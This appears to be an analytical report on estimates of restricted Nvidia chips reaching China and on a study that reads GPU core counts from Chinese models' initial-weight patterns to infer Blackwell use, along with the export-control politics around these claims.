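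Epoch AI seems to have described its results too confidently. It wrote that the true total was almost certainly above 300,000 H100-equivalents, but its model gives at least a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000. The diversion model alone gives a 5% chance that the total is below 180,000.

### How independent are the estimates?

Epoch AI points out that its median falls within the CNAS and ChinaTalk ranges, and that their medians fall within its range. Ranges this wide would be expected to overlap, and the estimates also share much of their evidence.

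ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from CNAS, and Epoch AI took its vendor numbers and sales volumes from the same source. All three estimates for 2024 therefore depend on the Wall Street Journal's count of about 70 distributors, and they are too high if many of those distributors were advertising the same chips. For 2025, both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI depend heavily on the Supermicro charges. The researchers also know each other's work. Epoch AI thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for feedback on its study.

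Epoch AI's two models overlap too. Five cases, including all three big broker deals, appear both on the diversion list and in the resale evidence. Epoch AI averages the two totals instead of adding them, so no chips are counted twice, but a dishonest broker could have influenced both models.

Double counting within the diversion list is possible but probably small. The 4,800 H100s in the broker Mike's Hong Kong warehouse could have come through one of the companies in the Singapore fraud case. An overlap between the two largest entries would be more serious, but Epoch AI thinks there is none, because Megaspeed and the intermediary in the Supermicro case appear to be different companies with different suppliers.

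C4ADS took an unusual approach and counted only what public records explicitly show. It found at least 56 restricted chips in the records of Chinese universities and research institutions over about six months. It also found 50 shipments from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At $30,000 per chip, that is around 450 chips, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000. C4ADS writes that its totals almost certainly understate the trade. Smugglers who label servers as tea or toys don't leave records that mention Nvidia. Still, the gap shows that much of any large total comes from extrapolation.

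### The officials' figure of 25,000

The lowest well-known figure is about 25,000 restricted chips. It comes from two unnamed Biden administration officials who spoke to Bloomberg in 2025, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The figure was their opinion, not an official count, and Bloomberg's report gave no method.

The officials must have meant chips that entered China in breach of the rules. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies legally bought about 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before each model became restricted. A count of every chip in China that now needs a licence would therefore exceed 400,000 even without smuggled ones.

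The figure also covers a shorter period than the later estimates. The Biden administration ended in January 2025, so the officials probably knew little about the Blackwell chips that arrived later. The figure is best compared with the estimates for 2024. A total of 25,000 chips is within CNAS's range, which ChinaTalk gives as 17,500 to 780,000, but well below Epoch AI's range of 66,000 to 440,000.

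The known allegations from 2024, which are the three broker deals and the Singapore fraud case, involve about 24,800 chips. If all of those chips reached China, they would make up nearly all of the officials' total, and almost none of it could have come from the 70 distributors or from undiscovered smuggling.

The officials may have been counting only chips they had specific evidence of. In that case, 25,000 would be the detected part of the trade, and dividing it by Epoch AI's 25% would give 100,000 chips, within both ranges for 2024. Or the officials might have been right and the brokers dishonest. One Chinese start-up founder, quoted in the Financial Times and cited by CNAS, estimated in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s, but a founder would have known mostly what others in the industry were saying.

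Epoch AI's earlier estimate was similar in size to the officials'. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which looked ahead to the second half of 2025, mentioned "tens of thousands" of high-performance chips that had probably been smuggled. Epoch AI's estimate later rose, partly because of chips that arrived in 2025, but mostly because of new allegations and the inclusion of undiscovered smuggling.

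### New evidence since April 2026

The most useful new check compares Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI). Traders may have hidden the shipments from Malaysian customs but declared them on arrival in China, where selling them is legal.

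If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers with the same mix of chips and prices that Epoch AI assumes for Supermicro, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Innocent explanations could account for part of the gap. Two countries' trade figures often differ because one records where goods were made and the other records their next stop. A server that Malaysia listed as an export to Hong Kong could appear in China's statistics as an import from Malaysia. The gap could also include servers without AI chips.

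This evidence is still valuable because it does not depend on vendor counts, brokers or a detection rate. It covers only one route, so it fits a total of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents better than one in the tens of thousands. It can't simply be added to the court cases, because both may include some of the same servers.

In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia has not said how many it found in those warehouses. If it found almost all of the missing 50,000, Epoch AI's diversion estimate would lose its second-largest case. But Grunewald also reports that two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers.

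The Information's allegation that companies in Alice Huang's network moved about 240,000 restricted chips into China would have a much larger effect. That is more than the 157,000 chips on Epoch AI's list and about half of its estimate for the whole trade. Grunewald writes that it is unclear how much of this overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases. If most of the chips were H100s or H200s, including them in the simplified calculation would add almost 770,000 H100-equivalents to the total. But such a large discovery would turn much of the undiscovered smuggling into known smuggling, so it would make more sense to conclude that the detection rate is higher than 25%.

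### The smuggled share of China's computing power

Estimates of the smuggled share range from 6% to about a third, partly because researchers divide by different totals.

| Estimate | Smuggled computing power as a share of | Median share |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, for running models | What China acquired in 2024 | 6% (range 1% to 30%) |
| CNAS, for training | What China acquired in 2024 | 10% (range 1% to 40%) |
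| ChinaTalk, including rented chips | All that China could use by early 2026 | 16% |
| ChinaTalk, excluding rented chips | All that was physically in China | 25% |
| Epoch AI | All that was physically in China at the end of 2025 | About a third |

CNAS gives two shares for the same chips, one for training and one for running models, because of the H20. It assumes that an H20 reaches 80% of its peak speed when running models, thanks to its fast memory, while an H100 reaches only 12%. On these assumptions, one H20 provides about as much usable computing power as one H100 for running models, but less than a quarter as much for training. China bought about a million H20s legally in 2024, which makes the smuggled H100s look less important for running models than for training.

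ChinaTalk estimates that, in H100-equivalents, China had 460,000 chips from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from domestic manufacturers such as Huawei, and could use another 1,026,000 remotely. It doesn't give the smuggled share, but these figures put it at 25% of the 1.8 million inside China and 16% of the 2.8 million total. Zakaria calls the remote-access estimate the most uncertain of all, so the 16% is less reliable than the 25%.

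Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino separately estimated the total from the computing power needed to train and run China's models, and reached nearly the same number. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later gave the two results as roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million. Their agreement supports the estimate of the total but not of the smuggled share, because a model needs the same computing power whether its chips are smuggled or rented.

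Epoch AI estimates a higher smuggled share than ChinaTalk mainly because it estimates more smuggling. Its figures imply that China obtained about 1.1 million H100-equivalents legally or from domestic manufacturers. Across its 90% range, the smuggled share runs from about 20% to nearly 60%, so Epoch AI cannot rule out that most of China's AI computing power was smuggled. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of remote access to the total would reduce Epoch AI's median share from about a third to less than a quarter.

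In November 2026 Grunewald wrote that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably made up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's figures put the combined share at 52%. More than two thirds of that 52% comes from renting chips remotely, which was generally legal until that month, so the total is not an estimate of smuggling, though it is easy to misquote as one.

Counting chips instead of computing power gives a much smaller share. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips would be about 10% of that total. The share of computing power is larger because smugglers mostly bring in fast chips, while many of China's legal chips are slow H20s.

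In October 2026, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That description is fair relative to the world market, since Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about 3% of the world's AI computing power. But that amount is also comparable to what xAI had at the time. ChinaTalk notes that nobody knows how much of it Chinese companies could assemble into large clusters without Nvidia's support.

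## DeepSeek and Blackwell chips: from unnamed sources to evidence in the model's weights

Estimates of the whole trade don't show which companies ended up with the chips, and no public court record identifies a leading Chinese lab as the final user. The most specific allegation about a lab came from press reports that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Outsiders could not test this until DeepSeek released the model several months later. A researcher then found that the model's weights contained traces of the chips that had generated them.

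### An allegation about an unreleased model

In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had been developing its next major model with several thousand Blackwell chips. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) described the report as saying that smugglers had taken the chips apart overseas and brought them into China. Nvidia told The Information that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which it said "seems far-fetched". DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

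The story made separate claims about the type of chip, the number and the route. Nvidia disputed only the route. If DeepSeek had been renting several thousand Blackwells in Malaysia, Nvidia's answer could still have been accurate. The route became easier to believe three months later, when US prosecutors in the Supermicro case described warehouses full of dummy servers.

In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips and was about to release it, according to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026). This was the second unnamed official in nine months to accuse DeepSeek of using restricted chips, after one said in June 2025 that it had H100s. The new official may have had separate intelligence or been repeating a two-month-old press report. Readers could not tell which, so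 it would have been a mistake to count the official's claim as independent of that report.

There was little else to check. Nobody outside the company could examine the weights of the model, V4, until its release in April. DeepSeek's documents were unlikely to help either, because labs seldom disclose their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in early May 2026. It noted that many reports said DeepSeek trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, but that the lab had not disclosed this in its model descriptions or technical papers. If DeepSeek leaves out Chinese chips that it is free to use, it can't be expected to list restricted American ones.

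The claimed figure of several thousand chips is plausible. Epoch AI later estimated that smugglers brought about 280,000 chips into China in 2025, around half of them Blackwells, so several thousand would have been a few percent of the supply. This is weak support for the claim, though, because someone inventing it could easily have chosen an equally plausible number.

### How a GPU generates the starting weights

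The technical evidence came on 12 November 2026, when Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. DePue used only weights that Chinese labs had publicly released.

Every weight in a model needs a starting value before training. Engineers use random-looking numbers, which a program calculates from a single number called the seed. In PyTorch, a popular software package for building models, this program is called Philox. The same seed and settings always produce the same numbers, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly.

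A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, and a GPU fills them quickly by dividing the work among many threads, which run in parallel. The seed gives each thread its own fixed list of numbers. The threads write their first numbers next to each other, then their second numbers after those, and so on. With N threads, each thread's consecutive numbers end up N positions apart.

Changing the number of threads therefore changes the numbers' positions but not their values. In this small example, A, B, C and D are threads, and A2 is the second number on thread A's list.

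| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

The two rows agree in the first three positions and never again, however long they get.

On a real GPU, the number of threads depends on the number of processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains that PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per core when it fills a large enough array.

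| Chips | Cores | Threads (cores × 2,048) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (server module), H800, H200 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

If an engineer uses the same seed to fill an array of a billion weights on an H100 (a Hopper chip) and on a B200 (a Blackwell chip), only the first 270,336 positions will agree, less than 0.03% of the array. This pattern is the hardware fingerprint. It distinguishes Hopper from Blackwell but not an H800 from an H100, so it cannot settle the older dispute over DeepSeek's H100s.

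### What survives training

Training changes almost all of a language model's weights, but some change much less than others. The model contains a table with a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and developers often reserve rows for tokens that never appear in the training text. Those rows stay almost exactly as the GPU first wrote them.

Most other weights keep only what Unemployment Labs calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values. A weak relationship can still be very strong evidence when there are enough weights. If the correlation between the old and new values is r, and there are n independent weights, the match stands out from random noise by roughly

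r × √n standard deviations.

A correlation of 0.01 is far too small to detect in a few hundred weights, but over 100 million weights it is 0.01 × √100,000,000, or 100 standard deviations, above zero.

Other researchers have found by a different method that a model's random start leaves lasting traces. *SeedPrints*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, reports that untrained models already favour certain outputs, depending on their seed. These preferences are weak, but they remained detectable throughout training in experiments on models built like Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) attributes them to the layers of an untrained model, which push its internal representations of different tokens towards one direction, determined only by the random start. The second paper also presents the SeedPrints method, so the two are probably not independent.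 Both make it more believable that traces survive training, but neither tests whether anyone can work out the number of cores from those traces.

### Searching for the seed and the core count

DePue knew neither the seed nor the number of threads, and so had to try combinations of both. For each combination, a program can calculate the starting weights it would have produced and compare them with the published ones. If the seed is right but the thread count is wrong, most of the numbers are in the wrong places and the match disappears. The combination that matches best therefore gives the number of threads, and dividing that by 2,048 gives the number of cores.

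DePue then tested the winning combination on weights left out of the search. A program that tries enough combinations will find one that fits some of the data by luck, but that fit will fail on new data.

The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, a tiny fraction of those possible, since PyTorch accepts about 18 billion billion seeds. The method probably works because engineers tend to choose small or memorable numbers, such as 42 or 1234. A lab that chose its seed at random from the whole range would be much harder to catch, which may be one reason DePue could not read every model.

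The study also regenerated the starting weights of two models on real chips. Antipov (2026) gives the results in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, an article on a Russian security news site. PyTorch on a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of those matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. A GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing lab Moonshot AI.

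These reproductions are the strongest evidence in the study. A row in a large model usually contains thousands of numbers, and a B300 generated the same numbers in the same order as DeepSeek's published ones. The eight V4-Flash rows that did not match may belong to tokens that occasionally appeared in training.

### Could the matches be luck?

Unemployment Labs gives the strength of each match in sigma, or standard deviations. A random comparison exceeds 3 sigma about once in 740 tries, so trillions of comparisons will produce much higher scores by chance. According to the study, the highest score expected by chance among 6 trillion combinations is about 8 sigma.

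That is slightly too high. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random comparison exceeds 7.3 sigma about once in 7 trillion tries, so the highest of 6 trillion scores should be around 7.3 or 7.4. The chance that any would reach 8 is about 1 in 270. A common shortcut for estimating the highest of N random scores, √(2 ln N), gives 7.7 for 6 trillion, which may have been rounded up to 8. The error is harmless because it makes the test slightly stricter.

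The strongest evidence for each of the six models that match Blackwell ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma. Even the weakest individual test in the study reaches 20 sigma, which is too high to be due to chance.

The top figure, 1,385 sigma, probably comes from the nearly untouched rows of V4-Flash. Rows in language models often contain 4,096 numbers, so 469 rows of that length would hold about 1.92 million. A perfect match over all of them would score √1,920,000, or about 1,386 sigma.

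The scores could be inflated if neighbouring weights tend to change together, because the program would then count the same evidence several times. But to turn a chance score of 8 into 49, the real noise would have to be six times as large as DePue assumed. With that much noise, some of the trillions of wrong combinations in the search would have produced huge scores too.

A high score doesn't rule out a systematic mistake, such as assigning a thread count to the wrong chip. The best check for this is to test the method on models whose hardware is already known. Developers had publicly named the hardware for 24 of the models DePue examined, and the method's results matched in every case. A method that was wrong 12% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 24 right, so this test alone shows only that errors are fairly rare. One of the most relevant cases is Nvidia's own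 Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia's technical report names the GB200 for one phase of its training, and the fingerprint shows the 152 cores expected for that chip.

### Which labs had switched

Six models from four labs match Blackwell, and earlier models from the same labs match Hopper.

| Lab | Latest Hopper match before the switch | Blackwell matches | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 |
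| | | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 152 |
| | | Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | 148 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 |

The six models may come from only five training runs. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, and Unemployment Labs thinks it may be K3 with further post-training.

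The table leaves out Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3. Most of its weights go back to the lab's Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot presumably added that part to an older model, so a single model can carry the fingerprints of two generations of chips. The case also shows that Moonshot had used two kinds of Blackwell system by the summer of 2026.

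Labs often build new models by continuing to train old ones, which leaves the old fingerprint in the weights. A Hopper match is therefore weak evidence that a lab had no Blackwells. The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. Yet Reuters found that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary was involved in a $1.52 billion order for Blackwell systems through Megaspeed. The systems may not have arrived, or Alibaba may have used them to serve customers or to train models it has not released.

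DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in LongCat-2.0, a model from the food delivery company Meituan. This is consistent with Meituan's claim that it trained the model entirely on another type of specialised AI chip, but a model can lack the fingerprint for other reasons, for example if its developer generated the starting weights on an ordinary processor.

The findings support part of what the unnamed sources said about DeepSeek. The US official told Reuters about V4's chips before the model's release, when the claim could still have proved wrong. Both versions of V4 then matched Blackwell. The official and The Information's sources evidently knew something about DeepSeek's hardware, or made a good guess, which gives their other claims somewhat more weight. But they could have known which chips DeepSeek used without knowing how it got them.

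### The AMD alternative

Unemployment Labs identified one other kind of chip that could leave the same pattern, AMD's MI300X. It can be set to use 148 or 152 of its processing units, and DePue confirmed that it then produces the same layouts. The study distinguished AMD's chips from Nvidia's by one of the calculations involved, for which they give very slightly different results.

*How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* describes separate experiments on such differences, in which a researcher ran AI models on dozens of combinations of hardware and software. Nearly every combination gave exactly the same result each time it was run, and the differences between combinations were consistent.

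In V4-Flash, DePue found 377 surviving values for which Nvidia and AMD chips should give different results. The published weights matched Nvidia in 363 and AMD in none, which rules out AMD for V4-Flash. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had changed them slightly.

The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a lab would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. The setup would be a little less strange for the four models that match 152 cores, because the MI300X has 304 units and a lab that ran each chip as two halves would get 152 without trying to imitate Nvidia. It would still be an odd way to train a large model. There is no such simple explanation for MiniMax-M3's 148 cores, and Kimi K3's surviving rows came out correctly on a real GB200.

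The United States also restricts exports of the MI300X to China. If one of the labs had used it, a writer would have to correct the name of the chip, but the question of how a Chinese lab got restricted hardware would remain.

### How many chips the runs needed

The fingerprint doesn't show how many chips were used, because a single GPU can generate the starting weights and leave the same pattern as a cluster of thousands. Unemployment Labs estimated cluster sizes separately. It calculated each run's total operations with the same rule of thumb that works for V3, then divided by the speed of a Blackwell chip at 35% of its peak and by an assumed run time of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash.

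| Model | Blackwell chips, best estimate | Range | Cost at $70,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000 to 1,500 | 250 to 4,500 | $70 million to $105 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000 to 2,500 | 750 to 6,000 | $140 million to $175 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 1,000 to 8,000 | $140 million to $210 million |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500 to 600 | 200 to 2,000 | $35 million to $42 million |
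| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100 to 1,650 | 400 to 6,500 | $77 million to $116 million |

The price per chip, which includes a share of the surrounding equipment, comes from a Wall Street Journal report on 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. The best estimates add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips, or $460 million to $650 million, in line with the study's total of more than half a billion dollars.

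Unemployment Labs checked the method on V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This check is weaker than it looks, because the estimate depends heavily on the length of the run. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 2.65 million GPU-hours at 35% of an H800's 16-bit peak. A run of six to eight weeks would need about 2,000 to 2,600 chips, but a run of two to three months, the study's usual assumption, would need only 1,200 to 1,800. The V3 estimate is accurate if the assumed length is roughly right, and DeepSeek's own figures put it at about eight weeks, but nobody outside the labs knows how long the newer runs took.

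An estimate based on 16-bit speed could greatly overstate the number of chips a lab needed if it used mostly 8-bit arithmetic.

The estimates also seem to have changed within days. On 16 November, Antipov gave about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and 12,000 for all five runs, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. The K3 estimate is at least 50% higher than the one in the table. DePue probably revised the figures, and acknowledges they are not very reliable.

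The best estimates for DeepSeek fit The Information's "several thousand" chips, but that figure is so vague that almost any large training run would fit it. V4-Flash and V4-Pro started on machines with different core counts, so DeepSeek used at least two kinds of Blackwell system. If each model also trained on the kind of machine it started on, the two runs together needed 3,000 to 4,000 chips, or fewer if the runs took longer.

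Unemployment Labs' strongest claim is that the labs' total spending on restricted chips is "likely in the billions of dollars". The fingerprints provide no evidence for this, though it may well be true. A lab that rents chips also doesn't pay the full price of buying them.

### Started on Blackwell, or trained on it?

Generating the starting weights takes a very small fraction of a model's training time. In principle, a lab could generate them on one borrowed B300, copy the file and train the model on H800s or Huawei chips. DePue's search of the published weights would give the same result as if the lab had done all the training on B300s.

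Labs have little reason to generate the starting weights on one kind of chip and train on another, since they normally generate them on the cluster that is about to train the model. In the 24 known cases, developers had disclosed their hardware, and it matched the chip that generated the starting weights every time. DeepSeek is also unlikely to have switched chips as a disguise, because hardly anyone was looking for fingerprints when it started these models. Blackwells therefore probably did at least part of the training for most of the six models, though this is much less certain than that they generated the starting weights. DeepSeek could also have begun training on Blackwells and moved to other chips partway through, or used several kinds at once.

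Unemployment Labs writes in its summary that the fingerprint supports the inference about training "without proving" it, but under its main findings it describes the models as reading as "Blackwell-trained". The press mostly used the stronger version. In its headline, Tom's Hardware reported an allegation that the labs had trained the models on "banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs", though the article says that Blackwells reach China "physically or virtually".

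### Where the chips were

A B300 produces exactly the same numbers in Shanghai as in Malaysia, so the fingerprint can't show whether anyone smuggled the chips, and Unemployment Labs doesn't claim that it can. Exporters need a US licence to send Blackwells to China, and no such licence is publicly known, so any Blackwells inside the country would almost certainly have arrived unlawfully. Renting them abroad was generally lawful until the remote access rule of November 2026.

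Foreign data centres had ample capacity for the labs' training runs. ByteDance was reportedly due to use 36,000 chips in Malaysia, about four times as many as the five training runs needed, on the study's best estimates. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use more than twice as much computing power remotely as smugglers had brought in. On those figures alone, a restricted chip used by a Chinese company is more likely to be rented abroad than smuggled into China. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans after the United States tightened its rules, which suggests that access to foreign data centres mattered a lot to them. Yet the newest models from both companies that DePue could read match Hopper chips.

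The evidence besides the fingerprint differs between the labs. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. If he meant the chips used for K3, they were outside China, and Moonshot's use of them may have been legal, depending on who bought them and what the exporter knew.

For DeepSeek, the main evidence that the chips were in China is still The Information's unnamed sources. SemiAnalysis's earlier finding that the lab mostly ran its own data centres makes their account somewhat more likely. V4-Pro's fingerprint may count slightly against it, because the GB200 and GB300 usually come in racks of 72 chips that weigh more than a ton, which smugglers would find harder to take apart and rebuild than ordinary eight-chip servers. But smuggling them is evidently possible, since a Shanghai company offered a GB300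 rack as collateral for a loan. DeepSeek could also have kept smuggled B200s in China for V4-Flash and rented a cluster abroad for V4-Pro.

No public evidence of the same quality exists for MiniMax or Ant Group. In all four cases, rental contracts, usage logs or the machines' serial numbers would settle the question that remains open after examining the weights.

The remote access rule will affect the labs even if they rented all their chips, because its threshold is about 200 B300s, roughly the lowest estimate for MiniMax's cluster, the smallest of the five.

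### Replies and attempts to repeat the work

As of early December, neither Nvidia nor any of the four labs appeared to have responded publicly to DePue's analysis. This silence is weak evidence either way, because a lab might prefer not to discuss its suppliers whether its chips were rented or smuggled.

Jensen Huang admitted to the Senate on 3 December that Nvidia's chips were being smuggled. That makes it harder for the company to dismiss a report as far-fetched just because it involves smuggling. But Huang was talking about smuggling in general, so his statement doesn't confirm The Information's account of DeepSeek.

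DePue published the code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat parts of the work. When Antipov wrote about it four days later, nobody had independently confirmed all the findings. Repeating the search would take a lot of computing, but checking its result takes very little. Anyone who has the seed can rent a B300, run PyTorch and compare the output with the rows in DeepSeek's published file. If the rows didn't match, other researchers could demonstrate the error within hours. Claims about the models that weren't reproduced on real chips are harder to check, because a critic would also need to examine how DePue calculated the scores.

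The method will probably become less useful now that labs know about it. A lab could generate its next model's starting weights on an H800 or an ordinary processor, choose a seed too large to find by searching, or overwrite the unused rows before publishing. Most of these steps would take almost no effort. The six models may be more informative than later ones because their developers probably did not know that anyone would look.

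## How the claims were used in political argument

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion of market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. As McKenna reported that evening, R1 could compete with OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek was said to have built it for under $6 million, around 3% to 5% of what o1 reportedly cost. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it a "Sputnik moment", and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly set up teams of engineers at Meta to find out how DeepSeek had done it.

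Little of this was new, and the market had not reacted comparably when DeepSeek published V3's training cost a month earlier. Allen told Congress that the media coverage was out of proportion to DeepSeek's technical achievements, and thought one reason was that users of free AI models had never before been able to watch a model reason. The crash is poor evidence about DeepSeek's chips because investors were reacting to a popular product and a cost figure that many of them misunderstood.

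### Opposite conclusions from the same facts

Within days, people were using DeepSeek to argue for opposite policies. The case that export controls had failed went roughly like this:

1. DeepSeek's models are close to the best American ones.
2. DeepSeek needed only about 2,000 chips of a reduced type.
3. So a shortage of chips does not hold back a good lab, and the controls mostly cost American companies sales.

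Supporters of tighter controls started from the same place:

1. DeepSeek's models are close to the best American ones.
2. DeepSeek had tens of thousands of chips, including some it should never have been able to get.
3. So chips do matter, and the government should close the routes by which they reach China.

The two statements about chips can both be true, because the first is about a single training run and the second is about everything the lab could use.

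The number of chips DeepSeek had does not settle whether the export controls are worth keeping. If it had few, a supporter of the controls can argue that such an efficient lab would do even better with more. If it had many, an opponent can argue that the controls let too many chips through to justify the lost sales. Choosing between these arguments requires knowing how much a lab's models improve with additional chips, and how many more chips it would have had without the controls.

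Some of the arguments did not depend on the disputed chip counts. Allen saw "some merit" in the view that the controls had failed, but rejected the idea that good AI doesn't need large numbers of chips. His main example of failure involved legal sales. Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s to slow their connections, so it had a product for China much sooner than US officials expected. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022 but didn't change the rule until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year before the change. The case for restricting the H20 didn't depend on the disputed counts either, since DeepSeek could buy that chip legally. The demand for a crackdown on smugglers was the only argument that required the claims about H100s to be true.

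### Who gained from which reading

| Party | If DeepSeek had few chips | If it had many, some of them smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Bad for its share price, useful against export controls | Good for its share price, but invites stricter rules |
| Rival US labs | Makes their own spending look wasteful | Explains DeepSeek's success and supports limits on a competitor |
| Advocates of controls | Weakens the claim that chips are decisive | Supports tougher enforcement, though too much smuggling makes controls look futile |
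| Chinese government | Suggests that US pressure does not work | Undermines the story of self-reliance and exposes suppliers to prosecution |
| DeepSeek | A reputation for brilliant engineering | Legal and political trouble |
| Investors | Good for anyone betting against Nvidia | Good for anyone who owns its shares |

Nvidia was in an awkward position because, to reassure investors, it needed people to believe that good AI takes a lot of chips, but in Washington it benefited from arguing that restricting chips achieved little.

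People with an interest in a claim are more likely to make it, whether or not it is true. If Nvidia would have denied large-scale smuggling either way, its denial should barely change anyone's mind, but that doesn't mean the smuggling happened. The same applies to claims of smuggling from a lab that wants its Chinese competitors to have fewer chips. The sensible response is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker, such as customs records or serial numbers.

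Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted stricter controls, yet he corrected his own claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Jensen Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips. In doing so, he gave up a position that he and the company had long held, as NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) noted.

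### Lobsters and baby bumps

An argument between Anthropic and Nvidia in the spring of 2025 shows how easily a dispute about interests can replace one about evidence. On 30 April Anthropic published its case for tightening the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing scheme due to take effect on 15 May. According to TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!*, it asked the government to lower the number of chips that countries in the rule's middle tier could buy without a licence, and to spend more on enforcement.

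Anthropic described China's smuggling operations as sophisticated, with "documented cases involving hundreds of millions of dollars worth of chips", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled*. Anthropic also said smugglers had hidden processors "in prosthetic baby bumps" and packed GPUs "alongside live lobsters".

Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in this way. It also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*. Anthropic answered that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company" and that smuggling and the use of shell companies were well documented.

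Both anecdotes came from real cases. TechSpot's *Nvidia denies chip smuggling claims involving fake pregnancies* describes a woman caught entering China with 202 Intel processors under a false belly, and two people whom Hong Kong customs officers arrested in 2023 over 70 "computer display cards" and 617 pounds of lobsters. The National's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip export debate* (2025) traces Anthropic's wording to a 2022 story on the hardware site Wccftech. Because that story predates the 2023 arrests, it can be the source only for the baby bump, unless the lobsters came from an earlier case.

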